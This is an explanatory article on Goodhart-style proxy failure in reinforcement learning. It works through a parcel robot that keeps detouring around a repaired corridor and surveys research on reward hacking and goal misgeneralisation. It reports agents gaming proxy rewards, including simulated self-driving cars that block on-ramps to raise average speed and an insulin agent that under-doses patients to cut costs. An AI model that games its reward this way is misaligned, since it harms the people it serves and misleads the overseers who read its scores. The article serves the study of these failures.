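# Goodhart-style proxy failure: how learned avoidance can outlast the reason for a penalty

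## Rewards, penalties and what they stand for

Goodhart-style proxy failure occurs when someone directs an agent with a signal that stands for an outcome, and the agent does well on the signal without bringing about the outcome. The name comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a half-joking remark about monetary policy in 1975. Most discussions of it concern agents that collect rewards they have not earned, but a less familiar form involves penalties. An agent that is penalized somewhere learns to avoid that place, and it can keep avoiding it long after the place has become harmless, because an agent that never returns cannot learn that the place has changed.

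Researchers can study this form most precisely in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error instead of being given the right answers. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts what it does next.

### A robot, a corridor and a detour

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a loading bay to an office and can take either a short corridor or a longer detour. Its designers set the reward at 8 for a delivery through the corridor and 5 for a delivery by the detour, because the corridor is quicker. Then a leak wets the corridor floor. The robot may now slip, break a parcel or knock somebody over, so the designers subtract 20 whenever it enters the corridor. The reward for a delivery through the corridor is now 8 − 20 = −12.

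A *state* is the agent's situation, as far as its inputs register it, such as being at the fork, in the corridor or at the office. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state. The *reward* is the number it receives after acting, and a *penalty* is a negative reward. The corridor is a *penalised state* while the deduction applies.

The agent's rule for choosing is its *policy*. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines this as a function, written π, that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. A robot fresh from the factory might have π(fork, corridor) = 0.5, which amounts to tossing a coin. After some trips over the wet floor the same figure might be 0.02, or zero. The agent adjusts its policy so as to raise its *return*, the total reward still to come. The version that researchers study most, as Barto notes, is the discounted return, which gives less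 weight to rewards that arrive later:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

A parcel run is short enough to need no discounting (γ = 1). Entering the corridor gives a reward of −20 and reaching the office gives 8, so the return is −12.

A *value estimate* is the agent's learned prediction of the return that will follow a state or an action. The agent forms these estimates internally from the rewards it has received from outside, and they can be wrong. An experienced robot in the wet building estimates about −12 for the corridor and 5 for the detour, and both estimates are accurate. The designers can change the reward in a minute by editing a line of code, but this does not change the estimate. In the simplest learning methods, the estimate for an action changes only when the agent takes that action and receives a reward for it.

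That is why *exploration* matters, which means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated payoff can settle on a poor one after a few unlucky early results. If payoffs change over time, even an agent whose estimates were once exactly right has to keep checking them.

Exploration lowers the average reward, though. Suppose the robot picks its route by coin toss on one trip in ten and otherwise takes the route with the higher estimate. It then enters the wet corridor on 5 per cent of trips. Each of those trips earns 17 less than the detour, so the average reward falls from 5 to 4.15. The robot is also carrying real parcels over a wet floor on those trips. Designers might therefore turn exploration off once the robot has learned its way around.

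### The penalty as a proxy

The penalty of 20 for entering the corridor is a number in the robot's program, not a measurement of an actual loss. The designers added it to prevent broken parcels, damage to the robot and people being knocked down. They want prompt deliveries without accidents, and this is the *intended outcome*. The numbers that train the robot are the *proxy reward*.

If the designers penalised only falls, the robot would have to fall, probably several times, to learn. They could make the penalty depend on whether the floor is wet if the robot had a sensor for that. Suppose it has none but can detect where it is, so the designers attach the penalty to the place. If a fall does 200 points' worth of damage and one wet trip in ten ends in a fall, the average damage per wet trip is 20 points. The robot receives that 20-point penalty on every trip, including the nine wet trips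 in ten that end without a fall.

This arrangement is reasonable because even a crude proxy can be adequate if it puts the options in the right order. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r\* for the objective the developers really have and r̃ for the reward they use in training. They count the reward as misspecified when r̃ fails to preserve the order of preference that r\* induces. They are writing about language models, where r̃ comes from human ratings, another model's judgments or automatic checks, but the same test applies to the robot. While the floor is wet, the designers prefer the detour, and the reward also ranks it first. The exact size of the penalty hardly matters, since any figure above 3 would put the corridor below the detour.

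The penalty cannot keep the options in the right order when the facts behind it change. The designers chose 20 because the floor was wet and wet floors cause falls, but the program contains only a location and a number.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's remark came from a much larger case in which a number stopped representing what officials thought it did. He was an adviser at the Bank of England in 1971, when the United Kingdom reformed its system of monetary control. The reform removed official ceilings on bank lending and ended the cartel through which the big banks had fixed their interest rates. The authorities meant to steer credit by market means instead, mainly through interest rates, and statistical relationships in past data suggested how money and lending would respond.

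Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that the relationships failed, with bank lending and the broad measure of money known as M3 rising far faster than past experience implied. Over one half-year in 1973, M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent. Goodhart traces much of the surprise to the gap between the rate banks charge on loans and the rate they pay on deposits. Under the cartel that gap had been constant throughout the data, so the equations had no term for it. Once the banks began to compete, the gap narrowed and at times turned negative. A company could then profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which increased both loans and deposits. Goodhart judged that much of the increase was artificial and of little significance for the real economy. M1, a narrower measure, stayed close to its predicted path. Before the reform, he had argued for giving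 M1 more weight, against the objection that M3 was the official index.

Goodhart presented his analysis of the reform at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The bank lists his paper on the British experience as the first to refer to what became known as Goodhart's law. In the original wording, any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". According to his later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), the central bank in each country that adopted a monetary target naturally picked the measure with the most stable past relationship to national income, and by 1975 those relationships seemed to have broken down most severely for the chosen measures. He also calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, which is worth remembering when people cite it as a theorem.

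The best-known version came two decades later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities that draws on an earlier chapter by Keith Hoskin about accountability. Strathern's wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's and much broader. Goodhart described what happens to a relationship between two quantities when a government tries to use one to control the other. Strathern's version applies to examination marks, hospital waiting times, or anything else an institution can count.

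In the usual account of how a measure fails, somebody has a reason to manipulate it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest past data and then applies it to people who know the formula and can alter their figures at a cost. Credit scoring is one example. If the formula gives a figure weight β, an applicant who shifts that figure by an amount a gains βa in predicted score at a cost of ca²/2. The best shift is therefore a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, the applicant shifts the figure by a half and the score comes out too high by 1, although the applicant's real prospects have not improved. A lender who knows the costs can calculate the inflation in advance and subtract it.

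The robot in the corridor does not fit this description well, because it has not manipulated anything and gains nothing from the arrangement. On a strict reading, its case may not fall under Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. In the corridor, a repair crew, rather than optimisation, will break the link between the penalty and the harm it stood for, which is why this report uses the term "Goodhart-style".

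Still, the British episode is closer to the robot than the popular slogan suggests. The companies that borrowed money to deposit it wanted a profit and did not care what happened to M3. The old relationship had depended on a background condition, the fixed gap between interest rates, which nobody had included in the equations because it had never varied. The corridor penalty also depends on a background condition, which is that the floor is wet.

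### The floor is repaired

Suppose a crew now fixes the leak and lays a new floor, and the designers turned exploration off some time ago for the reasons given above. The corridor is safe, and a delivery through it is worth 8 to the designers. A delivery by the detour is still worth 5, so each one loses 3. Two things could happen next.

In case A, the designers leave the penalty in place, perhaps because nobody told them about the repair or nobody remembered why the deduction was there. The corridor still gives a reward of −12. This deduction is now an *outdated penalty*, meaning that the robot would still incur it though the state no longer leads to the harm. The robot's estimate of −12 is accurate, so by the reward it has, it is right to take the detour. Exploration would not help, because each trip down the dry corridor would bring another −12. The fault lies in the reward, which now ranks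 the two routes in the opposite order to the designers' preference.

In case B, the designers delete the penalty. The corridor now gives a reward of 8, and the reward ranks the routes correctly again, but the robot still takes the detour. Its estimate for the corridor is still −12, from when the floor was wet, and because it never goes that way, it never receives the 8 that would begin to correct that estimate. This is *persistent avoidance*, staying away from a state after both the harm and the penalty are gone.

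| | Floor wet | Case A: floor repaired, penalty left in place | Case B: floor repaired, penalty deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger in the corridor | yes | no | no |
| Reward for the corridor | −12 | −12 | 8 |
| Reward for the detour | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot's estimate for the corridor | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Route the designers would prefer | detour | corridor | corridor |
| Route the robot takes | detour | detour | detour |

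The designers would have a hard time using the robot's log to tell cases A and B apart. In both cases, the log of a hundred trips shows a hundred detours, no penalties and a total reward of 500, and the parcels arrive late. The log would also be identical for a hundred trips made while the floor was still wet, when the robot was doing what it should. A count of zero penalties is therefore compatible with a well-behaved robot in a dangerous building, a stale rule, or a robot whose estimate is out of date, and anyone who uses the count to measure safety will approve of all three.

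The lateness is a better clue because it is the only thing the designers can observe that bears directly on the intended outcome, but it does not identify the cause. To find the cause, they have to look beyond the log. They can check whether the reward program still contains the deduction, or a technician can override the robot's choice and send it down the corridor once. The reward for that trip will be −12 in case A and 8 in case B.

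## How a reward can be satisfied without the intended outcome

After the repair, the robot keeps taking the detour, either because the penalty is still in its reward (case A) or because its value estimate is out of date (case B). Researchers have proposed several exact definitions of a reward that doesn't produce what its designers intended, and the corridor is small enough to test each one by hand. The definitions give different answers for case A, and none covers case B.

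### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from a goal

Manheim and Garrabrant classify Goodhart effects by why the proxy diverges from the goal. In the *regressional* variant, which affects every inexact measure, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scorers also selects for luck. Suppose a firm hires on a test in which ability and luck account equally for the spread of scores. A candidate who scores 10 points above average is then likely to be only about 5 points above average in ability.

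In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for no longer predicts damage as it did before. In the *causal* variant, the person using the measure changes its link to the goal by acting on the measure. A planner who relies on past wind speeds and then fills the site with windmills may slow the wind. The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

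The corridor most resembles the extremal variant. The penalty matched the average harm when the floor was wet but not once it was dry, much as the gauge is accurate only up to a certain speed. But in the extremal variant, selection on the proxy moves the system into the unfamiliar range, whereas the robot's pursuit of reward did not cause the floor to dry.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether an agent could improve on the proxy and, in doing so, do worse by the true reward. Write P(π) for the average return of a policy π under the proxy and T(π) for its average return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

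P(π) > P(π′) and T(π) < T(π′).

Both inequalities are strict, so a proxy that merely ties two policies of different true worth does not count.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom or the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although that is worth 2 to the owner. This proxy is hackable because the robot can score higher by switching to behaviour the owner values less. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot may randomise, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning the attic on half of all days scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while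 cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 and is worth 1.

The randomising robot is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. The theorem is easy to check on the corridor robot because its policy is a single number, the probability q of taking the corridor, and each return is linear in q.

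| | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Floor wet | 5 − 17q | 5 − 17q |
| Case A: floor repaired, penalty left in place | 5 + 3q | 5 − 17q |
| Case B: floor repaired, penalty deleted | 5 + 3q | 5 + 3q |

While the floor is wet, the proxy and true returns are equal for every policy, so the rewards are unhackable. In case A, whichever of two policies uses the corridor less has the higher proxy return and the lower true return, so any two different policies show that the rewards are hackable. In case B, the returns are equal again, and the reward correctly ranks the robot's policy, q = 0, last. Because the reward is correct, this failure needs a description other than reward hacking. One candidate is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations.

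Almost every proxy fails this test, and Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to produce hacking, since training may never lead the agent to the policy that exploits it. That is not reassuring in Case A, where the policy the proxy ranks first is also the one that loses the designers the most.

### A proxy that was once reasonable

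In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking to include sensible proxies that fail when optimised, but not rewards that were never sensible. For example, an agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed would do terribly, but it would be odd to say that it had hacked a proxy. Their definition starts from a *base policy*, which represents the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose a reward. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

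One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commuting times and choose average speed as the proxy. In ordinary driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But the cars optimised for average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380 under the optimised one.

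In the corridor example, the base policy is a coin toss between the two routes. While the floor is wet, the proxy and the true reward are identical, so their correlation is +1. In case A, the corridor is better by the true reward (8 against 5) but worse by the proxy (−12 against 5). With only two routes to compare, this makes the correlation −1. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude proxies that are negatively correlated with the true reward, so by their definition the robot is not hacking the reward. In case B, the correlation is +1, and a policy optimised for the present reward would use the corridor and earn 8. The robot earns 5, which is less than the 6.5 a coin toss would earn on average, but training fitted its policy to a reward that no longer exists.

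The verdict on case A can change if the building has a third route, across a yard where vans reverse, that is worth −30 by both rewards. Suppose the base policy is set by human porters who know the floor is dry and take the corridor on 90 per cent of trips, the detour on 5 per cent and the yard on 5 per cent. The correlation is then about 0.69, because the proxy scores the yard correctly. The porters average 5.95 in true reward and the optimised robot gets 5, so case A becomes reward hacking. If the base policy instead picks among the three routes at random, the correlation is about 0.84, but the average true reward is about −5.7, so the robot does much better than the base policy.

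The floor, the penalty and the robot's behaviour are the same in these versions. A real workplace has many more than two options, and an outdated penalty will usually be one faulty part of an otherwise sensible reward. Whether it leads to hacking in this sense then depends heavily on what the robot's behaviour is compared with. A robot that replaces well-informed porters is more likely to count as hacking than one that replaces nobody. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in proofs about a method for correcting faulty rewards, and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

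### Why more optimisation helps at first and then hurts

Average speed was a good guide to traffic flow until the cars optimised it too far. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later occasions for less. The return is then the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the return rises fastest. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and policies that never randomise sit at its corners.

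Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. While the policy is inside the solid, the true reward also rises if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's. Once the policy reaches a face, it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, and then every further gain on the proxy lowers the true reward. The danger is smaller when the proxy and the true reward start out close together, and it grows as training continues because each new face turns the path further from its original direction.

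Suppose a robot has an eight-hour shift and spends three hours delivering parcels, three checking labels and two idle. An hour of delivery is worth 1 and an hour of checking is worth 2, but the proxy counts only deliveries. Training first fills the idle hours with deliveries, which raises the true total from 9 to 11. After that, each extra hour of delivery replaces an hour of checking, so the proxy keeps rising while the true total falls. When the robot delivers for all eight hours, the true total is 8, lower than at the start.

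Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is by generating many small simulated worlds, including grids, branching trees and worlds with random connections. In each world, they drew two reward functions at random and blended them to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, from 30,400 data points. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often rewards written by people will fail, but it suggests that the pattern does not depend on unusual bad luck. The researchers also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule prevented the fall in every case but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and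 type of world.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, Neth asks when this process leaves things worse than they were. Neth starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the proxy omits some features that matter. Full optimisation drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, as happened to label checking in the schedule, but Neth points out that this alone does not prove harm. In one example, the world's value is its happiness plus its beauty, and the proxy measures only happiness. Optimisation ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss if the world began with 3 of each but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each.

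Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition under which optimisation becomes harmful, but it holds only if there is no limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces it with a less demanding condition. Some feature the proxy omits must be above its minimum today, and every outcome that puts it at its minimum must be worse than the present. Optimising the proxy far enough then leaves the true value lower than it started. Under this condition, the true value can also fall from the first step.

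Case A also produces an immediate fall, but for a different reason. The possible policies form a line, and after the repair, any move along it that raises the proxy lowers the true reward. A new robot that began by tossing a coin would be worth 6.5 a trip to the designers, and each step of training would bring it closer to 5. The best stopping rule would therefore prevent training altogether. The rise and fall reappear when the robot's performance is plotted against the date instead of the amount of training, because the penalty was useful until the day of the repair and has been harmful ever since.

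### Whether an outdated penalty is a case of Goodhart's law

The corridor case falls outside a strict reading of Goodhart's law because a repair crew, not optimisation, breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The repair would have separated the penalty from the harm even if no robot had ever trained on the reward. Similarly, a road sign that warns of ice is wrong in July because conditions have changed, and few people would call that an example of Goodhart's law.

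The distinction matters in practice because the usual remedies limit optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues stop it early, and Laidlaw and colleagues keep the new policy close to the base policy. Neither remedy would help with an outdated penalty. If the base policy were the robot's behaviour on the wet floor, a robot that stayed close to it would keep taking the detour.

The argument for including the corridor draws on the broader idea of *proxy failure*, which John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) define in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* as any divergence of a proxy from the goal behind it. They collect examples from neuroscience, economics and ecology. In Hanoi in 1902, for instance, French officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats appeared in the streets and some people began to farm rats. John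 and colleagues expect pressure towards such failures, even when nobody intends them, wherever the proxy has consequences for those it measures and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal.

John and colleagues also consider changes that nobody causes by pursuing the proxy. Whoever sets a proxy can account for only a limited number of situations, but an unlimited number may arise later. Even random change should therefore tend to pull a proxy away from its goal, and optimisation adds to the problem by steering the search towards situations where the two differ. For example, humans evolved to put on weight easily, which once stored energy for an uncertain future, and this tendency has outlasted the conditions that made it useful. The case resembles the corridor because the environment changed and nobody cheated. It is only an analogy, though,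 and John and colleagues acknowledge that their central hypothesis, that complexity makes proxy failure more likely, still needs rigorous testing.

Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant supports the same conclusion more narrowly. In one form of it, someone intervenes on something that lies between the goal and the measure. The wet floor lies between entering the corridor and breaking a parcel, so if the designers ordered the repair, they broke the link themselves. But the repair was meant to prevent falls, while the causal variant concerns somebody who intervenes to improve the measure.

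A better argument for inclusion is that optimisation makes the error more harmful. An outdated number does little damage if the robot ignores it. A robot that tossed a coin would be worth 6.5 a trip, while the optimised robot is worth 5 because it acts on the outdated number.

The strict reading is still more useful for classifying failures, because it separates those that need different remedies. Case A is a proxy failure in the broad sense used by John and colleagues, and it resembles Goodhart's law more in the damage it does than in its cause. Case B is neither a proxy failure nor an example of Goodhart's law, because its proxy is correct again.

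A measure that has lost its meaning can survive for a long time. John and colleagues describe Princeton University's attempt to halt grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it abandoned the policy. John and colleagues add that a poor measure may be worth keeping if better information is expensive. Competition limits this somewhat, because a company may go bankrupt if its internal measures drift too far from its profits, but many institutions face no equivalent test.

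### Why penalties are especially exposed

The best possible score under a reward made only of penalties is zero, and an agent can reach it by doing nothing. Suppose the designers had only penalized corridor entries. A robot that delivers every parcel by the detour would score zero, and so would a robot that never leaves the loading bay. If driving also carried even a small penalty for battery use, the idle robot would score higher. A reward for deliveries does not have this weakness, because the robot has to deliver something to earn it.

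Adding a reward for deliveries solves the problem only while at least one route has a positive total reward. Suppose a second leak wets the detour and the designers put a penalty of 20 there as well. The total reward is now −12 for the corridor, −15 for the detour and 0 for staying in the bay. Staying in the bay may be the right choice until the floors are dry. If the penalties remain after that, the designers lose 8 for every parcel that could have gone through the corridor, even though the penalty count is zero.

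A test for hackability will not detect this failure. Every policy that never enters a penalised state has a penalty count of zero, and Skalse and colleagues call a reward *trivial* on a set of policies if it ranks them all equally. A trivial reward is unhackable on that set because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The designer makes the mistake by taking a count of zero as evidence that the policy does its job well.

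An agent that keeps working may still shift its effort towards whatever its designers measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality when the evaluation covers only some of them. Suppose safety and delivery matter equally, the evaluation covers only safety, and quality grows with the square root of effort. If the agent responds half to the evaluation and half to what the designers want, it gives safety a weight of 1 and delivery a weight of 0.5. It then spends 80 per cent of its effort on safety, whereas the designers would choose 50 per cent. Wang and Huang present such distortion as inevitable, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that evaluation adds weight to whatever it covers. Their model is more useful for estimating how large the distortion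 will be.

Designers often count whatever is easy to record. *Building less-flawed metrics* notes that it is easier to collect data superficially related to a goal than to work out which data the goal requires. A position sensor can record each time a robot enters a corridor, but no sensor records the useful trips the robot did not make.

How serious such omissions are depends on what would have happened without the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare the value an agent produces with the value its designers would obtain without deploying it, and call the agent detrimental if it produces less. If the parcels would otherwise sit in the bay, the value without a robot is 0. The idle robot also produces 0 and the detouring robot produces 5, so neither is detrimental, though both could do better. If porters would otherwise carry the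 parcels through the dry corridor for a value of 8, both robots are detrimental.

A language model can make fewer false statements by declining to answer, which may leave its user no worse off than before, but in other settings holding back does direct harm. In a medical example from Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent controls insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritises reducing the cost of insulin. That cost acts as a penalty on treatment, which the agent can reduce by giving less insulin. Over time, even slightly smaller doses can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The true reward was about −72,600 under the base policy and about −599,000 under the policy optimised for the proxy.

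## Outdated penalties, surviving habits and wrong goals

A robot that detours around a dry corridor may be following a bad reward, or it may have learned the wrong thing from a good one. Four faults can produce this behaviour, and a log of detours looks the same for all of them.

A *mistaken penalty* is wrong from the start. Suppose the designers misread an accident report, and the leak was on another floor. The corridor has always been safe, so the deduction of 20 never represented any harm. An *outdated penalty* (case A) was correct until the repair. In both cases the reward misrepresents the harm, but the robot's estimate of the reward is accurate. Such errors are easy to make because, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them.

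In *persistent avoidance* (case B), the reward is right again and the robot's value estimate is false.

A different robot illustrates *goal misgeneralisation*. It has a camera, and moisture sensors in the floors trigger the deduction, so the reward is correct in every corridor, wet or dry. During training, the cleaners put a yellow cone in front of each wet floor and nowhere else. The camera picks up both the cone and the shine of the water, but the cone is easier to recognise, so the robot learns to avoid cones. After training ends, a crew repairs the corridor and leaves its cone behind, and the robot takes the detour. The robot has learned the wrong goal, because it avoids cones when it should avoid wet floors.

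*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the *ideal* objective that designers have in mind, the *design* objective that they write down, and the *revealed* objective that best describes what the system does. With a mistaken or outdated penalty, the design objective differs from the ideal one, while in persistent avoidance and goal misgeneralisation, the system's behaviour differs from the design objective.

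These faults also differ in how well the agent scores. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. If a mistaken or outdated penalty is still in force, the detour is the highest-scoring route. If the detour comes from a surviving habit or a wrong goal, another route would score higher under the current reward.

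### Four tests for one detour

Designers can find out more in four ways. They can delete the penalty and check whether the reward for a corridor trip changes. They can override the robot and force it to visit the corridor. They can tell it what each route now earns, if it can take in that information. They can also move the cone to the entrance of the detour, which separates the warning sign from the hazard's former location.

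| Fault | What is false | Delete the penalty | Force a visit | Tell the robot what each route earns | Move the cone to the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken penalty | the reward, from the start | corridor reward rises from −12 to 8 | reward of −12 | still takes the detour | still takes the detour |
| Outdated penalty | the reward, since the repair | corridor reward rises from −12 to 8 | reward of −12 | still takes the detour | still takes the detour |
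| Persistent avoidance | the value estimate | nothing left to delete | reward of 8 | takes the corridor, if it can use the information | still takes the detour |
| Goal misgeneralisation | the learned goal | corridor reward stays at 8 | reward of 8 | still takes the detour | takes the corridor |

A technician who knows only that the parcels are late can start with one forced trip, once somebody has checked that the floor is dry. If the trip earns −12, the reward is at fault. None of the four tests can distinguish a mistaken penalty from an outdated one, because the program, the floor and the robot are now the same in both cases, but accident records can. The designers need a better way of writing penalties if nobody ever slipped in the corridor, or a way of reviewing old ones if people slipped there until the repair.

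If the trip earns 8, the robot has learned something false, and the technician can move the cone to find out what. If the robot then takes the corridor, it was avoiding the cone, but if it still takes the detour, it probably has an old estimate for the corridor itself. Telling the robot the current rewards will help only if it uses such information to plan its route. The simple robot in the earlier examples has no way to receive that information, so it will need more forced trips.

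The cone robot's fault is more dangerous because the rule that keeps it out of a dry corridor also lets it drive onto any unmarked wet floor.

Deleting the penalty is the test most likely to mislead, because the robot will keep taking the detour. The designers may conclude that the penalty never caused the detour, when they have actually turned case A into case B. Faults can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system with an imperfectly specified goal can also misgeneralise. If the cone robot also had an outdated penalty, deleting it would not stop the robot from avoiding the cone.

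The line between persistent avoidance and goal misgeneralisation is less firm than the table suggests. Shah and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system could achieve the intended goal in a new setting but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Case B arguably meets that definition. The robot trained on a correct reward while the floor was wet, and in the dry building it behaves as if its goal were to deliver parcels without entering the corridor. Shah and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user's meetings keeps booking them when the user would prefer a video call.

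Distinguishing the two is still useful in practice. In case B, the robot learned something that was true but no longer is, and new visits to the corridor will correct it. The cone robot's rule was never right and worked only because cones and water always appeared together.

### Experiments with coins, shields and trees

Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation experimentally, and their best-known demonstration uses a test much like moving the cone. In CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels, the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct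 throughout, but in training it was equally consistent with "go right" and "get the coin". Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate can overstate how well it pursues them. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Learning to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends could account for the small difference. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

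Langosco and colleagues' agent has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the return. The two learned different errors. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's error, the agent would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. Instead, in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it ran straight through and kept going right. Correcting the value estimate might therefore not be enough to end the avoidance in a robot of this design. The policy is a separate product of training and could keep the robot on the detour until further training changed it.

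In a second experiment, a protective habit outlasts the threat, which comes closer to persistent avoidance. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world with apples, shields and monsters. The agent earns 1 for an apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys the next monster that touches the agent. They trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They then tested them all for 200 steps.

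Trained agents often destroyed every monster early in the test, which made shields useless. Agents trained in short episodes kept collecting shields anyway and gathered fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had already encountered worlds without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. The agents did not learn during the test, so the result shows that a habit carried over into new conditions, but not how long it would last if learning continued.

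Shah and colleagues examined continued learning in a third environment, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. The environment never resets and the agent never stops learning. There is room for ten trees, and new ones grow faster when more are standing. The formula in the main experiment gives a new tree a chance of about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The agent therefore gets the most reward in the long run by leaving trees standing when few remain.

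At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in chopping raised its reward, so its experience was equally consistent with "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As it became skilful, it cleared all the trees in most of the 256 copies of the world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three remained, and the woods recovered. By the end it chopped very little until at least seven trees were standing. In other runs, where trees could not regrow on empty ground, the agent never recovered from the deforestation.

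The tree-chopping agent had a correct reward and kept learning, but its own behaviour left it on bare ground, where almost nothing it did earned a reward and it had little experience that could correct it. The evidence that could correct the corridor robot is still available, but the robot never goes where it would find it.

An agent can even receive contrary evidence and not use it. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. Its inputs included the reward it had just received. When the partner was replaced with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Designers therefore can't be sure why a robot keeps taking the detour after they tell it the facts. The information may be irrelevant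 to its goal, or its training may never have given it a reason to use such information.

### How much contrary experience an agent needs

The share of training levels needed to teach the true goal varies between tasks, so the 2 per cent that helped in CoinRun does not apply generally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze tasks and varied the share of levels in which the true goal and the proxy goal called for different behaviour. In one task, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10 per cent, while a task in which the cheese usually lies on a dish needed only about 1 per cent.

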